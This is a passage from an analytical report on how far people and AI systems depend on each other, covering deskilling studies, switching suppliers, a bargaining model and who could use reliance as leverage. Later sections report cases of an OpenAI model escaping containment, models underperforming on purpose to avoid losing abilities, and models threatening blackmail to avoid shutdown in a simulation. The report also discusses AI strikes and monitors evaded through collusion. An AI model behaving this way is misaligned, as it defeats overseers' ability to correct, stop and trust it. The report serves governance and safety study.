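The researchers did not measure how much less work these people did, and ten volunteers can't represent workers in general. The volunteers also felt at a disadvantage because everyone around them still had AI, and that part of their loss would disappear if everyone lost it together. Adding up what each person would lose alone could therefore overstate the group's loss. It could also understate it, because someone who loses AI alone can still ask a colleague who has it.

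### Whether people lose the skills to manage without it

The loss will last longer if people can no longer do the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from a Polish study of colonoscopies. Experienced doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without its help afterwards.

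In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) regards this result as a signal that needs further testing, because the study compared two periods and other things may have changed between them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection rates. Only nineteen doctors took part, and two other measures of their performance did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill.

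A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
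|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. The trial is too small to rule out a serious loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also did no better with AI, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

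Short experiments have found clearer effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, and about half of the participants had AI help at first. After the researchers removed the AI, that group answered 76 per cent of the last three questions correctly, compared with 89 per cent for people who had never had it. The group that lost the AI also skipped more questions, which suggests that some of the gap came from lower motivation.

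In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles also did worse afterwards, solving 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with. Their results with AI also overstated how well they would do alone. An employer who sees only AI-assisted work may not notice that staff are getting worse at working without AI.

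People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the loss depends on how people use AI. In earlier studies, assistants that guided users without giving them the answer prevented losses, but their users did no better than people who worked without AI.

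Some people also keep what they learn from AI. Wu cites research in which customer support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. Most of the experiments that found losses were short, so they are better evidence about effort and early learning than about skills built over a career. The long-run loss could be small in some jobs and severe in others, and there is too little evidence to predict which.

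### How easily people can replace one AI with another

In Baldwin's example, someone with ten drugstores nearby does not depend on any one of them. Many AI users are in a similar position. GenAI.mil, for example, offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which come from three competing companies.

Developers can switch models quickly. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counted proposed code changes on GitHub that named a version of Anthropic's Claude as a contributor. Those naming Opus 4.5 fell from 2,348 in January 2026 to 782 in February, while those naming the new Opus 4.6 rose from 13 to 4,639. But Anthropic makes both models, so these figures do not show that switching to another company's model is as easy.

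For some people, a more capable model is not a good substitute for the one they are used to. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1 per cent of users, possibly several hundred thousand people, still chose it each day. The protests show that some users were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but not how many suffered lasting harm.

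A company that worries about losing access can download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and run the model on its own computers. The developer cannot then take the model away, although the company still needs chips and may want later versions. Many American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, have chosen Chinese models with downloadable weights. The Republican chairs of two House committees warned in November 2026 that removing these models would take years, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

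Rewriting a large program used to take years, but AI has made it much faster. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with about 535,000 lines of code, to another programming language in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at around $120,000, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

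These examples weaken the House chairs' warning but don't refute it. Programmers can test whether a rewritten program gives the same results as the old one. But two language models rarely give identical answers, so a company has to check whether the new one is good enough for each task. A large organisation may also need a long time to find every place where it uses the old model. Cheap rewriting helps a company leave one AI supplier only if it can use another supplier's AI to do the work.

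Replacing one supplier is also much easier than replacing several at once. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. If a large AI company shut down for weeks, its rivals might not have enough chips to take on its customers. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the whole industry was short of computing capacity. Europe faced a similar limit when it had to replace Russian gas.

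### What AI needs from people

AI systems cannot yet replace the people who make and maintain the hardware they run on. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the equipment that prints the finest circuits, and installing one of its newest machines takes about 250 engineers roughly six months. In 2023 the chipmaker TSMC delayed its first factory in Arizona because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. If this work stopped, existing AI systems would keep running at first, but they could not add chips or replace worn-out ones.

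AI's need for electricity is more urgent, because data centres often have enough diesel for only a day or two without the grid. People operate the grid's power stations, deliver fuel and repair lines after storms. Nobody has measured how long a modern grid would run without its workers, and the answer probably differs greatly between a region with hydroelectric dams and one that relies on coal deliveries.

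Figures from Meta give a rough idea of how often AI hardware needs repair. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips in 2024. It attributed 148 to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. If all 220 faults had been permanent and nobody had replaced the parts, the system would have lost chips at a rate of about 9 per cent a year. Many faults disappear after a restart, so the real loss might have been smaller, but pumps and cooling equipment would also have failed. AI could therefore probably go without new chips for much longer than it could go without electricity.

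AI also needs legal permission. A data centre requires a building permit and a connection to the grid, and the law in most places doesn't let an AI system own property or sign contracts for itself. This gives people another way to withhold what AI needs, without stopping work. Mohseni discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein to give AI systems the right to hold property and make contracts, so that they and people could trade repeatedly. That might make cooperation more attractive, but it would also remove some of AI's legal dependence on people. (AI may depend on people in other ways too, such as for the data they produce and the products they buy.)

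### OpenAI's pause in September and October 2026

Legal permission matters only if somebody can enforce a refusal. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and an employee ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

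OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It also decided to start a new training run instead of resuming training of the model that had got out. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI had tightened its security by then and barred internet access during frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported later that month. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that a central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

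This is good evidence that a developer can still stop its strongest models, and is sometimes willing to. But the suspension covered research and internal use, so customers lost nothing they relied on. Stopping a model that hospitals or banks use every day would be a harder decision. The model also seems to have been trying to answer its question, not to keep itself running. A model that resisted could be harder to stop, and so could one that thousands of people had already downloaded.

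### When machines could do the remaining work

According to Mohseni, AI will depend on people until it can do all the work that people do and robots can run the whole supply chain for computing. That dependence might never end if the economy keeps creating new tasks that only people can do.

Cotra's forecast is among the earliest, estimating that AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate between the two, 2040, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), but his estimate was for full automation. AI might become self-sufficient earlier than that, because it could maintain its own power stations and chip factories without being able to do every human job.

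Such dates can depend heavily on the framing of the question. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of fully automating every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of nearly seventy years is hard to justify. Both forecasts also predate the rapid progress of the past three years.

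Even after engineers build robots that can do most physical work, factories will need time to make enough of them. If there were 10,000 at first and the number doubled every year, it would take 11 years to reach 20 million. AI would depend on people for about that long if it needs tens of millions of workers, as Lee thinks. But if a few thousand are enough, as Cotra finds plausible, the first 10,000 robots could already replace those workers. Their disagreement about the number of workers could therefore matter as much as their disagreement about when robots will be good enough.

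Industrial robot installations have so far come nowhere near doubling each year. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed between 500,000 and 560,000 robots in each year from 2021 to 2024. Most of these are arms that repeat a few movements in one place, so demand for robots that could do a wider range of work might grow much faster. But people would still have to build the factories that make those robots until robots can do it.

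### What each side would lose

For now, AI would lose more from a complete break than people would. AI systems would eventually stop running without human work. People would lose a great deal of output, but most of those who worked before AI are still alive and have many of their skills. However, this comparison treats people as one group, and no single company or government controls all the work that AI needs.

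| What ends | Loss in the first days or weeks | Loss after the best adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| People lose one AI service | About a third fewer traders released new programs on the day of a long outage. Studies of Italy in 2023 found either no overall change or 6.4% less coding activity | Probably small if rivals have spare capacity. **Not measured** |
| People lose all AI | **Not measured.** Ten heavy users delayed work and accepted lower standards | **Not measured.** It depends on how much skill people keep, and the evidence conflicts |
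| AI loses power workers | Probably severe once fuel runs out or lines fail. **Not measured** | Total, until machines can run the grid |
| AI loses repair workers | Probably small at first. Figures from one system suggest a loss of up to about 9% of chips a year, if power and cooling continue | Total as machines wear out. **Timing not measured** |
| AI loses chipmakers and builders | Little for systems already running, but expansion stops | Total as existing chips fail. **Timing not measured** |
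| AI loses permission to operate | Immediate where the developer can enforce it, as in OpenAI's 11-day pause | **Not measured** for models that customers rely on or have downloaded |

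## A bargaining model of people and AI as reliance grows

Nobody has measured most of what people and AI would lose if their relationship ended, but a model can show how those losses would affect the terms people get. Mohseni built one to test the hope that the relationship will keep benefiting both sides whatever the AI cares about. In the model, people can end up worse off than they were before AI, even while the AI cannot do without them.

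### What the model contains

People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. What people get from their share depends on how productive the resources are in their hands, and each extra unit is worth less to them than the last:

people's payoff = 1 − e^(−productivity × share)

Before AI, people had all the resources and a productivity of 1, so the baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. If AI raises productivity to 4, people can match the baseline with a quarter of the resources, because 4 × 0.25 is also 1.

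The AI uses its own share to pursue a goal. It works at full output only if people get at least an upkeep share, which is enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it needs. If they get less, its output drops to a fraction of the full level. This fraction measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it would produce nothing without people to 1 if it would be self-sufficient.

| Parameter | What it measures | Value in the example |
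|---|---|---|
| Baseline share | The share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI | 0.25 |
| Upkeep share | The share that keeps people productive enough for the AI to work at full output | 0.1 |
| Independence | The fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people | 0 to 1 |
| Breakdown cost to people | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people would lose | 0.2 or 0.5 |
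| Breakdown cost to the AI | The output people could make the AI lose, as a fraction of its full output | 0 unless stated |
| Bargaining weight | The AI's advantages apart from fallbacks, such as patience and speed | 0 to 1 |

The two sides reach the Nash bargaining solution with these weights. The AI may care about people to some degree, but the first two results are for an AI that does not.

### How much an uncaring AI would give up

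Suppose an AI with all the resources would produce 100 with people's help and 60 without it. If it gave people 40 per cent of the resources, it would produce 60, the same as without their help. So an AI that doesn't care about people would give them at most a share of the resources equal to the share of its output that depends on their help. Here that is 40 per cent, more than the 25 per cent people need. With an independence of 0.8, the AI would give up at most 20 per cent, and people would get no more than 0.551.

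In this example, then, both sides can gain only if the AI's independence is below 0.75. In general, it must be below 1 minus the larger of the baseline share and the upkeep share. The AI's capability makes no difference by itself. An AI that produced 1,000 with people and 600 without them would still give up at most 40 per cent. However, Mohseni assumes that independence will rise with capability.

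People have a second source of leverage if they can make the AI lose output in a breakdown. Suppose a self-sufficient AI produces 100, and people could destroy 30 of it. The AI would give up as much as 30 per cent of the resources to prevent this. If its output grew to 1,000 and people could still destroy only 30, it would give up at most 3 per cent. But some threats grow with the AI. If people could disable a third of its data centres, it would lose a third of its output however capable it became. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests only on such threats as mutually beneficial, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

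### How people can lose ground while the AI still needs them

Bargaining may not produce an agreement even if one could benefit both sides. If an AI has nearly all the bargaining weight, people are left with their fallback or their upkeep, whichever is worth more to them.

Even when an AI would produce nothing without people, they can end up with little more than half of what they had before AI. An upkeep share of 0.1 gives them 1 − e^(−0.4), or 0.330. If people would lose 20 per cent of the baseline in a breakdown, their fallback is 0.506, and the AI has to match it by giving them about 18 per cent of the resources. If they would lose 50 per cent, their fallback is only 0.316, so the AI gives them only the upkeep share, and they get 0.330.

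This result depends heavily on the bargaining weight. If the two sides had equal weights in the second case, people would get about 40 per cent of the resources and a payoff of 0.80, well above the baseline. The next table gives the AI's bargaining weight at which people fall below the baseline, with the same productivity and upkeep share.

| AI's independence | Breakdown costs people 20% | Breakdown costs people 50% | Breakdown costs people 80% |
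|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

A fully dependent AI needs a large bargaining advantage to push people below the baseline, but an AI that could produce half its output alone needs hardly any advantage if people would lose half of what they had in a breakdown.

Mohseni also follows an invented path, which has no dates and is not a forecast, on which the AI's independence, its bargaining weight and people's losses if bargaining breaks down all rise together. Productivity is 3 on this path, so people need a third of the resources. An agreement that benefits both sides remains possible until the AI's independence reaches two thirds, but people fall below the baseline much earlier, when its independence is about 0.34 and its bargaining weight about 0.59.

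A wider search covered 16,384 combinations of parameters. With an AI that did not care about people, an agreement good for both sides was possible in 62.3 per cent of them, but the bargain produced one in only 36.8 per cent. The difference comes from the AI's bargaining weight. The bargain was good for both sides in 99.6 per cent of cases when independence, weight and breakdown cost were all low, and in 4.1 per cent when all three were high. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

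### Lost skills as a breakdown cost

In the paper, a breakdown harms people because they fight the AI or lose resources to it. Lost skills and dismantled alternatives seem reasonable to add, but this is an inference from the model, not one of its results. If it is right, people could fall from 0.506 to 0.330 by letting their skills lapse and closing the systems that work without AI, while the AI stayed as dependent on them as before.

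Two mathematical models of skill support the inference. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), people rely on AI more when it seems to outperform them, and their skill decays as they practise less. AI can then improve their results at first but make them worse in the long run than if they had never had it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) assumes that people need some existing skill to learn, so a population that has lost nearly all of its skill recovers very slowly even if the AI disappears.

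The second model has little evidence behind it. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting to a single figure, and one of those figures came from the disputed Polish colonoscopy study. They also compared their model with school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, but many other things affect such scores. Both models show how lasting losses could arise, but neither is a good guide to their size.

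An organisation can become reluctant to switch off an AI system long before it loses the power to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority and physical access but has no workable alternative to the system. Independent backup systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over would make shutting it down less disruptive.

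The model doesn't fully capture lost skills, though. The breakdown cost is a single number, so it doesn't show whether a loss lasts a year or is permanent. Some lost skills would also harm a dependent AI, which would lose little if people forgot how to write legal briefs but more if they forgot how to repair power lines. In the example, the upkeep payment also limits the damage to people. Once their breakdown cost reaches about 48 per cent of the baseline, losing more skills doesn't reduce what they get, as long as the AI still has to keep them working.

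### An AI that cares about people

A self-sufficient AI gains nothing by giving people anything, so people who can't threaten it stay above the baseline only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures how much the AI cares as alignment, the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to people's payoff instead of its own goal.

In the example with a productivity of 4, suppose the AI is self-sufficient and has all the bargaining weight. The required alignment is 0.40 if the AI can produce 1 unit towards its goal with all the resources, 0.87 if it can produce 10, and 0.99 if it can produce 100. A more capable AI gives up more of its own output for each unit of resources it leaves to people, so it has to care more about them to do so. The exact figures depend on the units used for the two payoffs, so they mean little by themselves.

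Care may also be hard to preserve when there are many AI systems. Suppose systems that keep more resources spread faster, and aligned ones leave a quarter of their resources to people. A misaligned system that keeps everything will spread unless penalties take at least a quarter of its resources on average. If monitors catch 60 per cent of misaligned systems and take half the resources of those they catch, the average loss is 30 per cent, which is enough. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. In this example, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a sixth of the population.

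### When people would halt the transition

People may want to stop AI's progress while they still have leverage, because of the commitment problem. Suppose today's agreement gives them 0.75, and a later one could give them 0.90 and leave the AI better off too. If the AI will have enough bargaining weight by then to limit them to 0.33, they will stop its progress now, unless the AI can bind itself beforehand to giving them 0.90.

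Moderate alignment can make people more likely to halt a transition that could benefit both them and the AI. In Mohseni's example, which has many possible versions of the second period, people halted such a transition in 65 per cent of versions when the AI did not care about them. With an alignment of 0.8, they did so in 86 per cent, because the AI already treated them so well that they had more to lose by continuing. These halts disappeared only once alignment passed about 0.995.

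Halting is easy in this model because people keep their current agreement and nobody else can continue without them. In practice, every leading developer would have to stop. OpenAI's 11-day pause showed that one company can stop for a short time, which is much easier than getting all of them to stop.

People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI that they found to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, whether or not it is aligned. Suppose that continuing is worth 100 to the AI and evaluators catch 60 per cent of attempts to hide ability. Hiding then has an expected benefit of 40, so the AI gains by hiding if the effort is a smaller loss than that. People would learn little from poor results, and catching an attempt would not show that the AI was misaligned. But in the model, an AI that evaluators catch is worse off than an honest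 one only by the effort of hiding. If people could make getting caught worse than being halted, the AI might do better by being honest.

### Suppliers who can undercut one another

AI could need human work without needing any particular group of people. Suppose it would pay up to 60 for work that either of two groups can do, and each group would have 20 without the job. If one asks for 40, the other can ask for 39, and they will undercut each other until the price is about 20. Each group ends up with about what it would have had without the job, even if the AI would produce nothing without the work.

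Groups that acted together could avoid this, as in Emerson's example of workers forming a union. A small group that controlled a chokepoint could also avoid it, but other people might not benefit. In Mohseni's example, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. This group stays above the baseline without any care from the AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is only 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining weight and more to lose from a breakdown. If it matched the small group in both respects, it would need no care at that level of independence.

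### The six recommendations

Mohseni makes six recommendations for the period in which people still have leverage:

1. Track how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still requires people, as well as how capable AI is.
2. Preserve people's ability to impose costs on AI if bargaining fails.
3. Build ways to commit AI to future terms while people can still halt the transition.
4. Don't base the decision to halt on capability alone, because capable AI would then have a reason to hide its abilities.
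5. Make the expected penalty for a misaligned system at least as large as the share that aligned systems leave to people, and choose monitors from outside the population they monitor.
6. Treat control of computing as a question of who benefits, as well as a question of safety.

The first would be the easiest to start, since governments could survey power stations and chip factories without settling the arguments about AI's goals. The third may be the hardest, because the commitment has to bind a party that could later outwit whoever enforces it.

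None of the six asks people to limit their own reliance on AI, which is a serious omission if lost skills raise the breakdown cost. In the example where the AI has all the bargaining weight, cutting the breakdown cost from 50 to 20 per cent would raise people's payoff from 0.330 to 0.506. In simulations by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserved much of their skill, though the real benefit could be quite different. Backup systems have limits too. Even with a breakdown cost of zero, an AI with all the bargaining weight would give people only the baseline, with no gain from the relationship.

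### Whether AI would bargain as one party

Most of these results treat all AI systems as a single bargainer. Mohseni also considers several AIs that compete to work with people, and finds that this competition raises people's share to the full fraction of output that people add. If the AI's independence is 0.5 and productivity is 4, people get half of the resources and a payoff of 0.865. A single AI with all the bargaining weight would give them their fallback or upkeep.

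Today's models differ in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69 to 71.5 per cent of the time in strategic games, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so 1.5 to 6.3 per cent of the time. The more cooperative models did not demand less when they bargained. Models that behave differently might still coordinate if they had a common interest, and copies of one model might do so easily.

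As long as AI needs people, competition between AI companies probably protects them more than the single-bargainer results suggest. But the version of the model with competing AIs treats people as one partner that the AIs bid for. If people also compete with one another, the terms they get will depend on whether human work or AI is scarcer.

### Whether capability brings bargaining weight

The danger to people before AI is self-sufficient depends mostly on the assumption that more capable AI gets more bargaining weight. In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the stronger model, Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more than Haiku 4.5 when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, at an average price of about $20. Employees rated the deals equally fair whichever model made them, so people at this kind of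 disadvantage may not notice it.

Other evidence complicates the link between capability and bargaining power. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models acting as buyers and sellers. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the gains and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. But the most capable model from Alibaba's Qwen family kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's Gemini kept 48 per cent. Differences in how patient the models were told to be accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the split. If this is typical, an AI's bargaining power may depend less on its capability than on the instructions its owner writes.

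People may also bargain harder against AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a game in which three players divided 12 points and any two could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI to the others. In mixed groups, these players earned about 18 per cent less, mainly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap remained when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. However, players who disliked an AI's terms could usually deal with someone else, and people who rely on AI may not have that option.

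None of these experiments had AI negotiate against people who depended on it. They make it plausible that better models get somewhat better terms, but they are far from showing that AI would get almost all the weight. That seems especially doubtful for an AI that depends fully on people, because it cannot win simply by being patient if its data centres would run out of diesel in two days.

### Whether people and AI need the same resources

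In the model, every unit of resources that people keep is one the AI cannot use. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, explains why people might still have well-paid work if AI were better at everything. Suppose some computing power could earn $1,000 by replacing a doctor for an hour or $2,000 by doing engineering. Its owner will use it for engineering, and a human doctor who produces $200 an hour still has a job. The doctor keeps the job because computing is scarce and people don't run on it. But people and AI both need energy and land. If AI's owners could turn energy into more computing cheaply enough, they might outbid people for that energy. Smith thinks that governments would probably prevent this, and that other bottlenecks in making chips may prevent it anyway.

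Mohseni replies that people have to add more to production than the share they need. If they add 10 per cent and need 25, they can keep their jobs and still be worse off than before AI. The reply is correct for those figures, but the share people need falls as they become more productive. With a productivity of 20 instead of 4, they would need only 5 per cent, and adding 10 would be enough.

People may also have income that doesn't come from work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at roughly one in three, but notes that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. In the model, people's share depends only on bargaining, so their property protects them only if they have the leverage to keep it.

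The model also counts some resources twice when relations break down. The AI's fallback is what it would produce alone with all the resources, but people would need about 70 per cent of those same resources to keep 80 per cent of their pre-AI payoff at their old productivity. If the AI would produce 80 alone with everything, it would produce only 24 with the remaining 30 per cent. It would therefore give up as much as 76 per cent of the resources to avoid a breakdown, instead of 20 per cent. The model can represent this as a breakdown cost to the AI, but Mohseni sets that cost to zero in most of the results. Those results therefore understate the leverage of people who could hold on to land and power stations. The result for a fully dependent AI is unaffected, because such an AI would produce nothing alone however many resources it had.

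### Whether AI would always want more

The claim that a self-sufficient AI needs almost perfect alignment depends on the assumption that its goals are insatiable, meaning that as it becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to that unit's value to people. When Mohseni repeated the parameter search without this assumption, no combination of parameters required an alignment of 0.9 or more.

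Economic growth could weaken the claim too. If people's productivity rose tenfold whenever the AI's output did, the required alignment in the earlier example would stay at 0.40. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that people's needs for land, food and energy can keep shrinking. That doubt is fair for food, but those needs may never be large compared with what a vast economy could provide.

An AI with modest goals might leave people alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep their baseline, because they would lose nothing in a breakdown. But this does not hold if lost skills count, because people who had forgotten how to run hospitals without AI would fall below the baseline if it left, even if it took nothing with it. Mohseni also grants Barnett's point that it would take few resources to satisfy people who care only about consumption, but adds that people who value being able to correct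 AI would still need it to care enough to accept correction.

### Whether laws or biology offer a way out

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria. Mohseni argues that they last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once motor vehicles replaced them. The decline of horses shows what can happen to a partner that nobody needs, but it is weak evidence about what will happen to people, who can own property, form coalitions and pass laws.

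Institutions might protect people after their work has lost its value, but Mohseni argues that if AI remains a tool, people's position depends on how much its controllers care about everyone else. If the law protects people instead, as in Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights, someone has to enforce it once people no longer can. That enforcer must be an AI that cares about people or has a built-in constraint, and either would be a form of alignment.

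This reply leaves out a third kind of enforcer. AI systems that trade with one another might want their own property to be secure, and might respect people's property because making exceptions would put their own at risk. People could then benefit from the law without any AI caring about them. But AI systems could instead agree on rules that protected only themselves, as human societies have often done. To prevent that, people would probably have to bring their property under the same legal system early, while AI still needed their consent.

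## Who could use human reliance on AI as leverage

Reliance on a technology gives leverage only to someone who can withhold that technology. If a hospital cannot work without an AI system, whoever can switch the system off has leverage over the hospital. Today that is usually the company that runs the system, or a government with power over that company.

An AI system could use the hospital's reliance for its own ends only if it wanted something that people could give it. It would also have to be able to refuse work or do it badly, and enough copies would have to do so together. The hospital would have to lack a good substitute and believe the threat.

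### Whether AI systems can withhold their work

AI systems already refuse some requests, but a refusal gives the AI itself no leverage if the developer can reverse it. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to solve the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

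An AI could also do its work badly on purpose. In 2024 the evaluation company Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more wrong answers on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. But an AI that does this secretly wins no concessions, because people cannot give in to a demand they have not heard. If the AI announced what it was doing, its developer would know which model to retrain.

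Copies of one model might be able to strike more easily than human workers, since they could all respond to a situation in the same way without communicating. Goldstein suggests that strikes at companies that employ AI workers could be an early step towards collective action by AI. However, an owner can repeat a request as often as it likes. If each copy refuses a task 95 per cent of the time, the owner will get the work done after 20 attempts on average, and rewording the request or retraining the model might take even less effort. For a strike to work, the copies would therefore have to keep refusing under nearly every prompt and after every attempt at retraining. There is no good evidence yet that AI systems in ordinary use have tried to strike.

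A model that went on strike would have much more leverage if rival companies' models also refused to work, since many users could otherwise switch to one of those. Goldstein recommends building AI systems with a wide range of designs that think in very different ways, to make it harder for them to act together.

### Models that made threats to avoid replacement

In a simulation that Anthropic published in 2025, an AI model in charge of a company's email learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) points out that some models made the threat while acknowledging that it was unethical.

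These results show that a model can recognise leverage and use it, at least in a fictional scenario where researchers deliberately gave it the opportunity and few other ways to reach its goals. Claude Opus 4 made the threat about 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, and 6.5 per cent when it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. Anthropic has reported far lower rates for later Claude models, but they also notice tests more often, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour outside tests has improved.

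In these experiments, though, the model threatened to reveal a secret, not to stop working. The threats did not depend on the company's reliance on the model, and the company in the story was about to stop using it. The experiments are evidence that models will sometimes coerce people, but they are little evidence of whether a model could do so by withholding work.

Sornette and colleagues argue that language models learn behaviour such as blackmail from the human record, in which it differs only in degree from ultimatums, unequal treaties and contracts imposed by a monopoly. Models have also read a great deal about strikes, embargoes and sanctions, so if Sornette and colleagues are right, models might imitate those too in a suitable situation. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model something to gain from refusing work that people could not do without the model.

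### What AI might ask for

A threat to stop work may be easier to believe from an AI than from a company, because an AI that earns nothing would not lose customers' fees by stopping, as a company would. But it would risk retraining or deletion, which could be a much greater loss if it has goals it wants to keep pursuing.

AI systems now receive almost none of the gains they create, because they are owned by companies and generally have no property rights. Wagner argues that one side can win a political concession from another only if the concession is worth more to the side that demands it than to the side that makes it. He was writing about states, so applying this to AI is an inference. He also assumed that the two sides had already bargained over money, which people and AI have not done. An AI that acquired leverage would therefore have unused leverage, and since it could not easily take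 money, it might ask for something else.

Some concessions of this kind would cost people very little. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 2 terabytes of storage, which costs less than $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices. This storage might matter a lot to a model that tries to avoid deletion. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

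Other concessions look just as easy to make but would weaken people in every later bargain. Goldstein's example is an off-switch. AI systems lose power if they accept one, and people lose power if they give one up, so a compromise is hard to find. The same is true of limits on AI's freedom to improve itself. People can store an old model without losing any means of control, but if they promised never to retrain it, they would give up a great deal of future leverage. They might also refuse demands that are easy to meet if they expected many more to follow, as Drezner's adversaries do.

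### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies and governments can use human reliance on AI as leverage before any of these conditions are met. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

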